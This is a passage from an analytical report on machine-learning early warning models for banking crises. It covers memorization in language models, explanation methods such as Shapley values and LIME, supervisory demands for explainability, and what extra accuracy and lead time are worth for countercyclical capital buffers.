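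A researcher might give a language model Ireland's indicators for early 2006 and ask for the probability of a crisis within three years. The model's training data includes many accounts of how Irish banks failed, so a high probability may reflect memorization rather than skill at interpreting the indicators. Removing the country's name and the date may not help, because the numbers themselves can identify the episode. In the study by Bluwstein and colleagues, extreme trees reached an AUC of 0.82 from a meaningless series that only identified the year, and a language model has far more information about each year than those trees had.

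The usual safeguard of refitting the model on earlier data doesn't work here because the researcher can't refit the pre-trained part. A developer could train a language model only on text written before 2006, but would have much less text to work with. Researchers can also check for memorization by asking the model to name the country and year from the indicators alone. Success would show that the test is contaminated, but failure would not rule out contamination.

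The safest test uses events that happened after the model's training ended. *FinDeepForecast* (2026) is a live benchmark that tests AI research agents on financial forecasts, including forecasts of banking system stress, credit booms and busts, and contagion from abroad. A live benchmark avoids hindsight, but the shortage of crises is again a problem. Laeven and Valencia's list averages about three crises a year worldwide, so collecting 17, the number in Chen and colleagues' test, would take about six years.

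Researchers underuse even past data for testing. *Language Modeling for the Future of Finance* (2025), a survey, finds that they use less data from around 2009 and 2020 than from neighbouring years, and that most models learn from stable conditions. Pre-trained models are the most plausible answer to the data shortage, but there will be very little evidence for them until someone publishes a clean test on banking crises.

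### Rare, dissimilar and changing crises

Some economists doubt that model design can overcome the problem. Danielsson and Uthemann (2024) point out that a systemic crisis hits a typical OECD country about one year in 43, so 150 years of national history contain three or four crises. They add that each crisis is different, and that even terabytes of daily market data contain little information about extreme events. They had already argued in *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations* (2023) that the rarity and uniqueness of crises hinder machine learning.

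Correia and colleagues offer the best evidence against the claim that every crisis is unique. Failing banks in the 1880s and the 2000s showed much the same pattern of rising losses and growing reliance on expensive funding, even though deposit insurance and a central bank were introduced in between. Greenwood and colleagues' red zones also recur across decades. Danielsson and Uthemann can reply that the trigger and the channel through which losses spread still differ each time, and that 60 percent of the variation in the US failure rate is unexplained.

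Neither side of this dispute gives much support to deep networks. A logit can find a few simple features that crises share, and no model can learn from crises that have nothing in common. A deep network has an advantage only if crises share a pattern that is too complicated for a logit, or for an economist to write by hand, but regular enough to learn from a few dozen examples. Such patterns may exist. The interaction between credit growth and the yield curve that Bluwstein and colleagues report is a modest example, but once known, it can be added to a logit as one extra term.

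Synthetic data are another proposed remedy. *Beyond the Norm* (2025), a survey of ways to generate artificial examples of rare events, argues that they let institutions train models on a wider variety of extreme scenarios than history provides. But a generator fitted to the 37 real crises can only produce variations on them. A generator based on economic theory adds information if the theory is right, and otherwise trains the network on the theory's mistakes. Synthetic crises are more useful for testing whether a network could detect a known pattern in a sample of realistic size, and advocates of deep networks could easily run that test.

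Changes in behaviour are a harder problem. Danielsson and Uthemann cite the Lucas critique, which holds that relationships estimated under one policy may not hold under another because people adapt to it. They also cite Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being reliable once officials use it as a target. If a central bank restricts bank lending whenever the credit gap is high, borrowers may turn to lenders outside the banking system, and the gap will understate the risk. *Metis AI* (2026) draws a related contrast between predicting whether a borrower will default, which AI does accurately, and modelling markets that react to the models.

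Changes in behaviour can also undermine a logit, but a network that relies on many fine-grained relationships is probably more vulnerable to them, and an analyst will find it harder to see which relationship has failed. Refitting helps only once new crises have occurred under the new behaviour.

Successful warnings also distort the training data. If a warning leads officials to raise capital requirements and no crisis follows, the next version's data will record those conditions as safe. A researcher could add past policy measures as inputs, but the model would then need more parameters. Danielsson and Uthemann still want the authorities to build their own AI systems and expertise, monitor how firms use AI, and prepare crisis facilities that work automatically. They expect private firms' use of AI to make crises faster and more severe.

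## Whether explanation methods make a complex model accountable

A central bank that orders its banks to hold more capital has to justify the order to the banks, parliament and the public. If a model's warning contributed to the decision, officials must be able to explain why the model flags this country rather than its neighbours, why it does so now rather than three years ago, and which indicator would have to change for the warning to end. Bluwstein and colleagues favour machine learning, but they too write that policymakers must explain the reasons for their decisions and cannot simply point to a black box.

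A logit is accountable because anyone can check its arithmetic. An average of hundreds of trees, or a network with thousands of weights, involves too much arithmetic to follow, so its users run a second calculation on the finished model to estimate how much each input mattered. Crisis researchers mostly use Shapley values for this.

### Dividing a score between two inputs

Lloyd Shapley devised his formula in 1953 to divide a group's winnings among its members. Joseph (2019), in *Machine learning for financial crisis prediction*, a set of slides on an early version of the study by Bluwstein and colleagues, gives the example of three siblings, one strong, one tall and one smart, who steal apples from a neighbour's tree. What the tall one adds depends on who else is there, so the formula averages what each sibling adds to every possible group of the others. With inputs in place of siblings,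 it reads:

φⱼ = Σ [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [f(S and j) − f(S)]

Here φⱼ is the share credited to input j, and n is the number of inputs. The sum covers every set S of inputs other than j, including the empty set, and |S| is the number of inputs in S. The payoff f(S) is what the model achieves with only the inputs in S. The fraction is the probability that exactly the inputs in S come before j when all the inputs are put in random order.

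Chen and colleagues used the AUC of their temporal convolutional network as the payoff. With share prices and GDP growth as the only inputs, their results were:

| Inputs given to the network | AUC |
|---|---|
| None (chance) | 0.500 |
| Share prices | 0.597 |
| GDP growth | 0.747 |
| Both | 0.711 |

With two inputs, the fraction is always one half:

Share prices = ½ (0.597 − 0.500) + ½ (0.711 − 0.747) = 0.030

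GDP growth = ½ (0.747 − 0.500) + ½ (0.711 − 0.597) = 0.181

The shares add up to 0.211, the amount by which the two-input network beats chance. Share prices get a positive share even though adding them to growth made the network worse, because the formula averages that loss with the gain from using share prices alone.

With all five inputs, each input's share is an average over 16 comparisons. Chen and colleagues report shares of 0.122 for share prices, 0.114 for GDP growth, 0.064 for loans, and slightly negative values for house prices and the current account. They advise policymakers to concentrate on share prices and growth. But 0.104 of the 0.122 comes from a single comparison, between the full network and the one without share prices, which had an implausible AUC of 0.244. If that training run had scored 0.5, like a model with no skill, share prices would get 0.071 and growth 0.126.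 The formula is exact, but any error in the AUC scores carries over into the shares.

### Dividing one prediction

Chen and colleagues divided a score for the whole test period among the network's inputs. Their figures indicate which inputs made the network accurate on average, but an official cannot use them to explain why the network flagged Spain in a given year. That would require dividing the predicted probability for one country at one date.

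A model cannot run with inputs missing. To find f(S), the analyst keeps the country's own values for the inputs in S, fills in the others from past observations (the background data), and averages the resulting predictions. The decision tree used earlier to explain splitting shows how this works. It gives a crisis probability of 7 percent when credit growth is low, 14 percent when credit growth is high and the yield curve is normal, and 81 percent when credit growth is high and the curve is inverted. Suppose 30 of its 100 training observations have an inverted curve. For a country with high credit growth and an inverted curve, the average predictions are:

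| What the analyst keeps | Average prediction |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 20 percent |
| High credit growth | 34 percent |
| Inverted curve | 29 percent |
| Both | 81 percent |

The formula attributes 33 percentage points to credit growth and 28 to the yield curve. Together they account for the whole difference between the average prediction of 20 percent and this country's 81 percent. An official could fairly summarize this by saying that credit contributed slightly more than interest rates.

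However, it would be a poor guide to what has to change. If credit growth fell below the tree's cut-off, the probability would drop by 74 points, to 7 percent, rather than by 33. If the curve returned to normal instead, the probability would drop by 67 points. Either change alone would remove most of the predicted risk, because the tree gives a high probability only when both conditions are present. A Shapley value splits the effect of that combination between the two variables.

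The analyst can change one input and run the model again to produce what supervisors call a counterfactual explanation. This works for any model, including a logit, and ordinary people find it easy to understand. It assumes that the other indicators stay the same, and it describes the model rather than the economy. If credit growth only accompanies the real cause of crises, restricting credit will lower the predicted risk without changing the true risk. An analyst cannot rule this out with either a logit or a network.

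The shares are harder to compute for sequence models because each lag of an indicator is a separate input. Twelve indicators form 4,096 combinations, while five indicators with five lags each form 25 inputs and more than 33 million combinations. The analyst therefore has to estimate the shares from a sample of combinations or treat the five lags of an indicator as one input. Grouping the lags leaves only 32 combinations but hides which years mattered, although the use of timing is the supposed advantage of a sequence model.

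### What the trees relied on

Bluwstein and colleagues applied the method to every prediction of their extreme trees and four other models. They averaged the size of each indicator's contributions, ignoring the sign, and expressed it as a share of the total. For the extreme trees, the slope of the global yield curve accounted for 23 percent, global credit growth for 18 percent, and the domestic versions of these two indicators for 11 percent each. No other indicator exceeded 7 percent. The two global indicators ranked highest in all five models, including the logit and the neural network, and the domestic ones generally came next.

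That agreement is reassuring, since a ranking that only one method produced might be a quirk of that method. The shape of the relationships also makes economic sense, because predicted risk rises sharply only once credit growth is well above the 3 percent threshold.

The breakdowns over time come closer to what an official needs. Several indicators contributed to the warning before Sweden's 1991 crisis, and domestic credit was a large part of it. Before 2008, global credit growth dominated in Sweden and the United States, while in Spain domestic credit also contributed strongly, which fits the Spanish housing boom. Across all countries, global credit was by far the most important indicator in the run-up to 2008, but not in any other period. Before the Second World War, the global yield curve and domestic credit did the most to distinguish pre-crisis years from calm ones.

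A global indicator has almost the same value in every country, so it can explain why risk is high at a given time but does little to explain why it is high in a particular country. Germany and Switzerland both had falling credit relative to GDP before 2008, and Bluwstein and colleagues attribute their crises to their banks' exposure abroad, which is not among the model's 12 inputs. A national authority cannot change global credit growth. It could make its banks hold more capital, but it would have to justify that to banks whose own lending was not growing.

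These breakdowns also benefit from hindsight because they come from cross-validation. The trees that produced Sweden's warning for 2007 were trained on data from the same years in other countries. An official using a model trained only on earlier crises would probably have seen a smaller contribution from global credit, and perhaps a different explanation.

### Testing whether a contribution is reliable

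A Shapley value measures how much an input moved the prediction, whether or not the prediction was right. A model could give heavy weight to an indicator that has no connection with crises. Joseph (2019) proposed a test for this, called a Shapley regression, in *Parametric inference with universal function approximators*.

The analyst first trains the model on one part of the data and calculates Shapley values for the rest. A second, simple regression then uses these values in place of the raw indicators to explain what actually happened. For crises, the second regression is a logit:

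z = β₀ + β₁φ₁ + β₂φ₂ + … + βₖφₖ

The coefficient should approach 1 if the model has learned an indicator's true effect, because the indicator's Shapley values then align with the outcomes, and it should be close to 0 if the indicator's contributions are noise. The null hypothesis is that the coefficient is zero or less. For an ordinary linear model, the method returns the model itself, with every coefficient equal to 1, so Joseph presents it as an extension of standard regression testing.

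The table compares the result for the extreme trees with that for the ordinary logit on the same indicators. A p-value below 0.05 is the usual standard for statistical significance. The logit p-values come from Joseph's slides.

| Indicator | Share of the trees' predictions | p-value, Shapley regression | p-value, logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global yield curve slope | 0.23 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 |
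| Global credit growth | 0.18 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 |
| Domestic yield curve slope | 0.11 | 0.001 | below 0.001 |
| Domestic credit growth | 0.11 | below 0.001 | 0.002 |
| Inflation | 0.07 | 0.003 | 0.160 |
| Debt service ratio | 0.05 | 0.472 | 0.347 |
| Consumption | 0.05 | 0.058 | 0.003 |
| Investment | 0.04 | 0.010 | 0.016 |
| Share prices | 0.04 | 0.039 | 0.451 |

The two methods agree on the four leading indicators and on investment. The debt service ratio is the sixth most influential indicator in the trees, but the test shows that its contributions have no reliable connection with actual crises, so an official should not cite it as a reason for a warning.

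The p-values make the test look more exact than it is. Bluwstein and colleagues account for each country-year appearing 100 times in the regression, once per repetition of the cross-validation. They otherwise treat country-years as independent, although crises tend to hit many countries at once. Results for the smaller indicators also changed between versions of the work. Broad money had a p-value of 0.08 in the 2019 slides and 0.81 in the 2021 paper.

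Joseph's theory has a condition on sample size too. Suppose the model's errors shrink in proportion to m^(−ξ) as the number of training observations, m, increases. For the test to be valid:

number of test observations ≤ m^(2ξ)

A well-specified regression converges at a rate of ξ = 0.5, which allows the test data to be as large as the training data. With 1,000 training observations, the test data can have at most about 250 observations at ξ = 0.4 and 32 at ξ = 0.25. Bluwstein and colleagues used about 1,000 observations for training and 250 for testing, so their statistical test is valid only if the trees learn nearly as fast as a well-specified regression. Joseph notes that flexible methods often learn more slowly. He also assumes that observations are independent, but crisis data do not meet that assumption.

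A Shapley regression coefficient does not show whether an indicator raises or lowers risk, so Bluwstein and colleagues took the directions in their table from the logit. That works when a higher value always means more risk, but a single sign cannot describe an indicator that is dangerous at both extremes.

### Inputs that move together

Economic indicators usually move together, so the share of a prediction credited to each is partly a matter of convention. Suppose household debt and house prices always rise together, and a model uses only household debt, which adds 20 points to the prediction. If the analyst fills in missing inputs independently of the known ones, debt gets all 20 points. If the analyst fills them in with values that usually accompany the known ones, each indicator gets 10, because house prices reveal the level of debt. Both results follow from the same formula, but the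 first describes how the model works, while the second describes how informative each indicator is about the prediction.

Bluwstein and colleagues used the first approach, which requires the model to make predictions for combinations of inputs that may never have occurred, such as Spain's credit growth in 2006 with interest rates from the 1920s. Trees and neural networks can give erratic predictions for such combinations because no training data constrain them.

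The problem affects some of their results more than others. The typical correlation between a country's own credit growth and global credit growth is 0.28, low enough to separate the two fairly well. For the yield curve it is 0.51, and it reaches 0.77 in one country, so the split between global and domestic interest rates is less reliable. Joseph suggests checking the size of the interaction terms. If they are small, dependence between the inputs probably matters little for the main shares. In the extreme trees, the interaction between the global yield curve and domestic credit has a share of 0.074, which is larger than that of eight of the 12 indicators and too large to ignore.

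### Explanations that differ by method

The best-known alternative to Shapley values is LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), and the two methods can disagree. LIME makes small changes to a country's indicators, records how the model's predictions respond, and fits a simple linear model to the responses. If the country with an 81 percent probability in the tree example has credit growth and a yield curve far from the tree's cut-offs, small changes would never cross a cut-off. LIME would then give both indicators zero importance, while the Shapley method gives them 33 and 28 points. The results differ because LIME measures sensitivity to small changes, while Shapley values measure each indicator's contribution to the difference from an average country. An official who does not know this could wrongly conclude that one of the methods is faulty.

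Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, compared six explanation methods on four datasets and eight models, including an LSTM, and found that the methods often disagreed. Of the 25 data scientists they interviewed, 21 had often run into such disagreements in their work. In 86 percent of responses to a separate survey, people either resolved the disagreement by an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or did not know how to resolve it.

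One of their measures, feature agreement, is the share of the top inputs that two explanations have in common. The scores of Chen and colleagues can be compared in a similar way, although they concern the network's accuracy rather than single predictions. GDP growth and the current account are the top two inputs when ranked by how well each predicts alone, but share prices and loans are the top two when ranked by how much the full network loses without each input. The two lists share no inputs, so their feature agreement is zero. The Shapley values are highest for share prices and growth, and lowest for the current account.

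Explanation methods can also disagree about whether a factor pushed a prediction up or down. One data scientist described two explanations of the same loan refusal, one treating a past bankruptcy as a reason for the refusal and the other as a reason against it. A central bank whose methods disagreed in this way about credit growth would have no usable explanation.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training a model to reduce disagreement between explanation methods as well as to predict accurately. This may give users more consistent explanations, but methods that agree because the model was trained to make them agree are not independent evidence. Bose and Bouraoui (2026), in *Beyond Greenwashing*, used SHAP (a popular implementation of Shapley values) and LIME together in a model of foreign investment in 147 countries, and argue that researchers should formally test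 whether the two agree. This is a sensible check on the explanation but not on the model, since two methods can agree perfectly about a model that predicts badly.

### Accurate explanations of a bad model

Shapley values always add up to the model's prediction, whether or not the prediction is correct. The random forest in the Bundesbank study fitted its training data almost perfectly but had no skill on new data. An analyst could have broken down each of its false alarms into contributions from credit, house prices and the current account, and the breakdown would have matched exactly how the forest produced the alarm. A minister would have found it convincing, because economists expect those indicators to matter.

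An explanation can increase trust in a model without making it more accurate. A Shapley regression on new data is a partial safeguard, since the contributions an inaccurate random forest assigns to its predictors should show little connection with later outcomes. But the regression needs crises in the new data, and their scarcity limits tests of explanations as much as tests of forecasts.

### Models that are readable by design

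The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that people making high-stakes decisions should use interpretable models instead of trying to explain black boxes. An explanation that always matched the model would be the model itself, so any simpler explanation must be wrong in some cases. She also argued that when the data are a table of meaningful indicators, researchers can often find an interpretable model that predicts about as well as a black box.

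Crisis prediction uses that kind of data. In the forecasting test by Bluwstein and colleagues, extreme trees had no statistically significant lead over the logit, which supports Rudin. Their cross-validation favors extreme trees, and someone who trusts that result could reasonably accept a less readable model to avoid about 150 false alarms.

Readability also has limits. Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025), in *Managing explanations*, cite research suggesting that people can follow only about seven rules at once. The ten-indicator logit already exceeds that, and the country-specific logits of Fouliard and colleagues have up to 48 inputs. A small tree is easy to read, but Alessi and Detken's tree started with a different indicator when they ended the data in 2006.

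A generalised additive model is a middle course between a logit and a black box. It replaces each straight-line term of a logit with a curve that the computer fits to the data:

z = β₀ + g₁(x₁) + g₂(x₂) + … + gₖ(xₖ)

An official can print each curve and read off what an indicator adds. Suppose β₀ is −3, and the credit curve is flat up to growth of 3 percent and then rises by 0.4 for each further point. A country with 3 percent credit growth has a crisis probability of 5 percent, and one with 8 percent has a probability of 27 percent. If an inverted yield curve adds another 1.0, the second country reaches 50 percent. A plain logit cannot represent the flat stretch, which is visible in the chart without Shapley values.

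The basic additive model cannot represent interactions beyond those a logit already has. A modeller can add a term for one or two pairs of indicators and show it as a coloured grid. The global yield curve and domestic credit would be the obvious first choice. The curves would still be estimated from few crises. Global credit mattered so much only before 2008, so the steep part of its curve would be estimated largely from that one wave of crises.

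There is little direct evidence on how well these models predict crises, except for the model that produced the UK warning in the test by Fouliard and colleagues. Neither the Bundesbank comparison nor the one by Bluwstein and colleagues reports results for an additive model. Adding one to either comparison would be an easy way to test Rudin's claim.

### The logit's explanation also changes

The logit's explanations can be less firm than its defenders claim. Bluwstein and colleagues fitted four versions of the model to the same 1,249 observations, adding one indicator at a time. The table shows three of the coefficients, each for a one-standard-deviation rise in its indicator.

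| Indicator | Domestic indicators, no yield curve | Global credit added | Domestic yield curve added | Global yield curve added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debt service ratio | 0.615 | 0.528 | 0.355 | 0.158 |
| Inflation | −0.509 | −0.561 | −0.414 | −0.238 |
| Domestic credit growth | 0.420 | 0.360 | 0.362 | 0.426 |
| AUC on the same data | 0.756 | 0.785 | 0.836 | 0.852 |

In the first version, the debt service ratio has the largest coefficient, and a rise of one standard deviation multiplies the odds of being in a pre-crisis window by 1.85. In the last version, the multiplier is 1.17 and the coefficient is smaller than its standard error. An official using the first version would tell the public that the burden of interest payments was the main warning sign, while one using the last would hardly mention it.

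The overlap between indicators explains the change. Bluwstein and colleagues calculated the debt service ratio by multiplying credit by the long-term interest rate and dividing by GDP, so it carries some of the same information as credit and the yield curve. When those were missing, the ratio stood in for them. The Bundesbank study found that coefficients changed little from year to year, but it kept the same ten indicators throughout, so it did not test the effect of removing some.

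A logit's user knows exactly how the model reached its probability, but not whether another reasonable set of indicators would have led to a different explanation. Shapley values have the same weakness, because an input's Shapley value in a linear model is its coefficient multiplied by its distance from the average. For trees and networks, the choice of explanation method and background data adds further uncertainty. Shifts in a logit's coefficients between versions are at least easy to find, since fitting four versions takes seconds and the standard errors give some warning.

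Domestic credit growth kept almost the same coefficient in all four versions and was among the four leading indicators in every machine learning model. An explanation that holds when the other variables and the method change is much safer to use in public than one that depends on a single specification.

### What supervisors ask for

Supervisors have had to decide how much explanation to demand from banks and insurers. *Managing explanations*, by Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, published in September 2025 by the Financial Stability Institute of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), reviews guidance on managing model risk in Canada, Japan, the United Arab Emirates, the UK and the US. Most of this guidance does not mention explainability but implies it by requiring boards to understand their models and independent staff to check that the methods are sound. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues doubt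 that deep networks could meet these rules if supervisors applied them strictly.

They do not think explanation methods are enough to make a complex model accountable. The weaknesses they list include explanations that misrepresent the model, change drastically after small changes in the data, or seem plausible but are misleading. They add that no accepted standard exists for judging whether an explanation is correct. They suggest requiring several methods at once for complex models, which would at least show where the methods disagree.

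Their most significant proposal is to let firms use some models that fall short of the standard, provided the shortfall is limited and the model's performance is "unambiguously and significantly better" than that of simpler ones. Firms would also need safeguards, such as frequent stability tests, human oversight and automatic mechanisms that stop the model in extreme conditions. Where firms use such models to calculate regulatory capital, supervisors could limit them to certain types of risk or set a floor under the capital figure they produce.

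The International Association of Insurance Supervisors is somewhat more cautious in a July 2025 paper that Pérez-Cruz and colleagues summarise. It suggests that insurers could use only simple models, or use complex ones only to challenge and fine-tune traditional ones. Where risks are high and explanation tools are weak, insurers could consider a simpler model.

None of this binds a central bank's own crisis models, though central banks are adopting the same techniques. A&O Shearman's *BIS publishes report on the use of AI for policy purposes* (2025), a law firm's summary, describes an October 2025 BIS report on how authorities increasingly use machine learning in their own monetary and financial stability work. If a central bank held itself to the standard proposed for commercial banks, it could not yet justify replacing its logit model with extreme trees, because the trees' forecasting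 advantage is too small to be unambiguous.

There could be a case for running both the trees and the logit. The trees would be used to challenge the logit, as the insurance supervisors suggest, and when the two disagreed, analysts would examine the country's banks, property market and foreign lending. Officials would then base the public case for acting on the analysts' findings, which they can explain without Shapley values.

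## What extra accuracy and lead time are worth to a policymaker

A central bank that believes a warning has one tool designed for the purpose, the countercyclical capital buffer. It lets a national authority require banks to hold extra shareholders' capital while credit is booming and drop the requirement when losses arrive. According to *Countercyclical capital buffers* (2026), from the Basel Committee, which sets global standards for bank regulation, the buffer usually ranges from zero to 2.5 percent of risk-weighted assets, a measure of a bank's loans and other assets that counts riskier ones for more. A bank with 200 billion euros of risk-weighted assets would need up to 5 billion euros of additional capital.

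Authorities announce an increase in capital requirements up to 12 months before it takes effect, to give banks time to find the capital, while a cut takes effect at once. Suppose a crisis starts in the third quarter of 2008, and a model first flags the country on data for the second quarter. If credit and GDP figures take a quarter to arrive, the authority sees the warning just as the crisis begins. Even if it acts immediately, with 12 months' notice the higher requirement applies only from the third quarter of 2009.

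Raising the capital buffer late can also do harm, because banks can meet a higher requirement by lending less. Coudert and Idier (2017), who built a warning system for ten euro area countries, argue that raising the buffer just before a crisis would only worsen the banks' situation, and they recommend forecasting at least one to three years ahead. Denmark likewise builds the buffer early and gradually, partly because risks can take time to appear in the data, according to the Systemic Risk Council's *The Countercyclical Capital Buffer*.

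With one quarter's warning, supervisors could inspect the weakest banks, prepare emergency lending, or release a buffer they had built earlier, but they would not have time to build a new one.

### Timing, stability and ease of interpretation

Mathias Drehmann and Mikael Juselius, then economists at the BIS, worked out what these delays imply for early warning indicators. *The credit-to-GDP gap and countercyclical capital buffers* (Drehmann and Tsatsaronis, 2014) summarises their criteria as timing, stability and ease of interpretation, in addition to statistical accuracy.

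A warning can come too late or too early to be useful. In their draft *Improving EWIs for banking crises*, Drehmann and Juselius (2012) add up the delays in data, in officials' decisions and in banks' compliance, and conclude that a signal should arrive at least one and a half to two years before a crisis. Basel's original guidance was stricter and said an indicator should cross its threshold "at least 2–3 years prior to a crisis". But a signal more than about five years ahead is too early, because booms are popular, critics will argue that this time is different, and political pressure can weaken a measure long before a crisis.

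A stable signal does not switch on and off from quarter to quarter. Officials tend to watch a trend for some time before they act, and they can't sensibly phase in a requirement over a year if the reason for it disappears after three months. This criterion is hard for deep networks to meet. The LSTM of Bei and Zhu sometimes changed its predictions substantially after small changes in the training data, so a central bank that refitted such a network every quarter could see a warning vanish although little in the economy had changed.

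Easy interpretation has practical value because policymakers are likely to ignore forecasts they find hard to understand. Drehmann and Tsatsaronis think this favours single indicators. Drehmann, Juselius and Quincy (2024), in *Aggregate debt servicing and the limit on private credit*, recommend the debt service ratio partly because it fluctuates around a stable level, which makes its signals easy to understand.

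Drehmann and Juselius computed a separate AUC for each quarter before a crisis, using 27 economies and 25 crises. The debt service ratio was extremely accurate in the last four quarters before a crisis and steadily less accurate in earlier ones. The credit gap did consistently well even five years ahead, while the property price gap peaked two to three years ahead. Some of the AUCs were close to 1, which is implausibly high compared with the 0.852 that the Bundesbank logit reached on new data, so the pattern over time is more informative than the level. Drehmann and Tsatsaronis found a similar pattern in 26 countries, with the credit gap best from five to two years ahead and the debt service ratio best nearer the crisis. An indicator can therefore be the most accurate in a test with a one-year horizon and still be of little use for setting the buffer.

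### The horizons that studies test

The table applies the same calculation to several studies. It starts with the latest warning that each study counts as correct and assumes that data arrive after one quarter, the authority decides immediately, and banks get the full 12 months.

| Study | Warnings counted as correct | When a buffer based on the latest one takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| Beutel and colleagues | 5 to 12 quarters ahead | As the crisis starts |
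| Alessi and Detken | One to five years ahead | One quarter into the crisis |
| Fouliard and colleagues | Up to 12 quarters ahead, including the last four | A year into the crisis |
| Bluwstein and colleagues | One and two calendar years ahead | The year after the crisis year |
| Tölö | One to five years ahead | The year after the crisis year, at the one-year horizon |
| Chen and colleagues | The next year | The year after the crisis year |

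Bluwstein and colleagues write that predictions up to two years ahead would give policymakers time to activate the buffer. For a crisis in 2008, a warning based on 2006 data would come in time, because officials would have those data by early 2007. Complete data for 2007 arrive only in early 2008, which is too late. Roughly half of the study's 95 pre-crisis observations come from the year just before a crisis, and the 80 percent hit rate covers both years together. In the worst case, where the model caught every observation from that later year, only about 30 of the 76 correct warnings would come in time for a buffer.

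### Whether deep networks warn earlier

The evidence for deep networks shows how well they rank observations at a fixed horizon, not whether they warn earlier. Chen and colleagues and Ristolainen each used a single horizon, and the gain cited from Tölö's study is a lower false alarm rate at a given hit rate. No published test appears to compare the dates on which a deep network and a logit begin issuing uninterrupted warnings when both have the same data and the same false alarm rate.

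The usual scores cannot replace that test. Suppose two models each flag six of the eight quarters in the Bundesbank window. One flags the quarters from 12 to 7 before the crisis, and the other those from 10 to 5. Both have a hit rate of 75 percent. The first model warns half a year earlier but gives no signal in the last two quarters of the window, and officials could take this to mean that the risk has passed and cancel the increase. The second starts later but keeps flagging until the window ends, and most officials would probably prefer it.

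Long lead times have so far come from the choice of indicators. The European Central Bank's domestic systemic risk indicator is a weighted average in which experts choose the risk categories and every component has a weight of at least 5 percent. According to Macrosynergy's *Signaling systemic risk*, it starts to rise above normal around four to five years before systemic crises. A researcher who wants earlier warnings can use slow-moving indicators like these in a logit and move the pre-crisis window back. A neural network might do better with the same inputs, but nobody seems to have shown this.

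### What 150 fewer false alarms are worth

The best-documented gain in accuracy comes from the tree ensembles of Bluwstein and colleagues, who call the false alarm rate a possible measure of the cost of unnecessary policy interventions. At an 80 percent hit rate, the false alarm rate is 31 percent for the logit and 18 percent for the trees. In their sample of 1,249 country-years, 95 of them pre-crisis, the trees would therefore raise about 208 false alarms instead of 358.

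| | Logit | Extreme trees |
|---|---|---|
| Correct warnings | 76 | 76 |
| False alarms | 358 | 208 |
| Share of warnings that are correct | 17.5% | 26.8% |
| Chance of being in a pre-crisis year when the model does not warn | 2.3% | 2.0% |

Without any model, the chance of being in a pre-crisis year is 7.6 percent. A warning from the logit raises it to 17.5 percent, and a warning from the trees raises it to 27 percent, so almost three-quarters of the trees' warnings are still wrong. When the models don't warn, they are almost equally reassuring. For a single country, using the trees instead of the logit means 13 fewer false alarms per hundred calm years, or about one fewer every eight calm years. The true gain is probably smaller, because these rates come from cross-validation.

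Whether that matters depends on what the two kinds of error cost. Drehmann and Juselius set this out in a simple model. Requiring the buffer costs R whether or not a crisis comes. If one does come, the buffer avoids damage V, which is the cost of the crisis multiplied by the share of it that the buffer can prevent. Acting on a warning pays on average if:

q × V > R

Here q is the probability that a crisis follows the warning. For the logit, q is 17.5 percent, so acting on its warnings is worthwhile only if V is more than 5.7 times R. For the trees, V only has to be more than 3.7 times R. The table gives the total net benefit of acting on every warning in the sample, in units of R, counting each flagged year as a separate decision.

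| V divided by R | Logit | Extreme trees |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | −54 | 96 |
| 8 | 174 | 324 |
| 20 | 1,086 | 1,236 |
| 50 | 3,366 | 3,516 |

The trees' advantage is 150 R, the cost of 150 needless years of regulation, whatever the value of V. If V is five times R, this advantage determines whether the model is worth following. If V is 50 times R, it adds only about 4 percent. A policymaker who cared that much about crises would also lower the threshold for both models.

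Nobody knows the ratio of V to R. Drehmann and Tsatsaronis cite median estimates that raising capital requirements by one percentage point lowers GDP by 0.1 to 0.2 percent at first but has a positive effect in the long run. A full 2.5-point buffer might therefore cost 0.25 to 0.5 percent of GDP. Suppose a crisis costs 20 percent of a year's GDP and the buffer prevents a tenth of the damage. V is then 2 percent of GDP, or four to eight times R. The trees' accuracy matters most in this range. If the buffer prevents a quarter of the damage, the ratio is 10 to 20 and the choice of model matters much less.

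Drehmann simulated realistic values for these costs and found that almost any attitude could be reasonable, including caring only about missed crises or only about false alarms. This is why he and Juselius score indicators by AUC. Relative usefulness, by contrast, requires a choice of µ. At the 7.6 percent frequency in these data, setting µ at 0.5 means assuming that V is about 13 times R.

Officials may also weigh the errors differently from society. A needless restriction during a boom brings immediate criticism, and the official who imposed it cannot point to a crisis it prevented. Officials may also learn to ignore a model that is wrong five times out of six, which would make reducing false alarms worth more than calculated.

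### Holding a buffer all the time

An authority without a useful model must either always require the buffer or never require it. Always requiring it is better if V is more than about 13 times R, by the same rule with q at 7.6 percent. Regulators have been moving part of the way towards always requiring a buffer. The Basel Committee (2024) reports that a growing number of jurisdictions have introduced a positive neutral buffer, which banks hold even when risks are neither subdued nor elevated. The authority can release it after a sudden shock, including one unrelated to credit. The Philippines adopted a positive neutral buffer in 2026 and gave its large banks a year to comply (Daily Guardian, *BSP approves bank capital buffer reform*, 2026).

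Requiring banks to hold a capital buffer in normal times lowers the value of any early warning model, because a warning then only has to justify an increase above that neutral level, and banks have some protection if the model misses a crisis. Drehmann and Juselius argue, conversely, that even fairly imprecise indicators can reduce the need for permanently high requirements, and so save some of their cost.

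### Whether the probabilities can be trusted

The rule q × V > R requires an accurate probability, but the AUC only measures how well a model ranks observations. If a model is well calibrated, about 30 percent of the observations to which it gives a 30 percent probability, for example, turn out to be pre-crisis.

Flexible models often fail this test because researchers balance crisis and non-crisis observations before training. In the data of Bluwstein and colleagues, making the two groups equal multiplies the predicted odds of a crisis by about 12, so a true probability of 20 percent appears as 75 percent. Dividing the predicted odds by 12 corrects the error if crises remain as common as in the past.

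There have been too few crises to check reliably whether a model's probabilities are well calibrated. Suppose a model gives 50 observations a probability of 30 percent, and because crises come in waves, these carry as much information as ten independent ones. The standard error of the share that turn out to precede a crisis is then 14 points, so any share from about 2 to 58 percent would be consistent with a well-calibrated model. Logits face the same shortage of evidence, but they have an advantage. If a logit is fitted with an intercept and without rebalancing the data, its average probability always equals the actual share of pre-crisis observations in its training sample.

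Officials can more safely use these models to decide which countries to examine first than to supply a figure such as 27 percent for a cost calculation.

### Warnings that prevent the crisis

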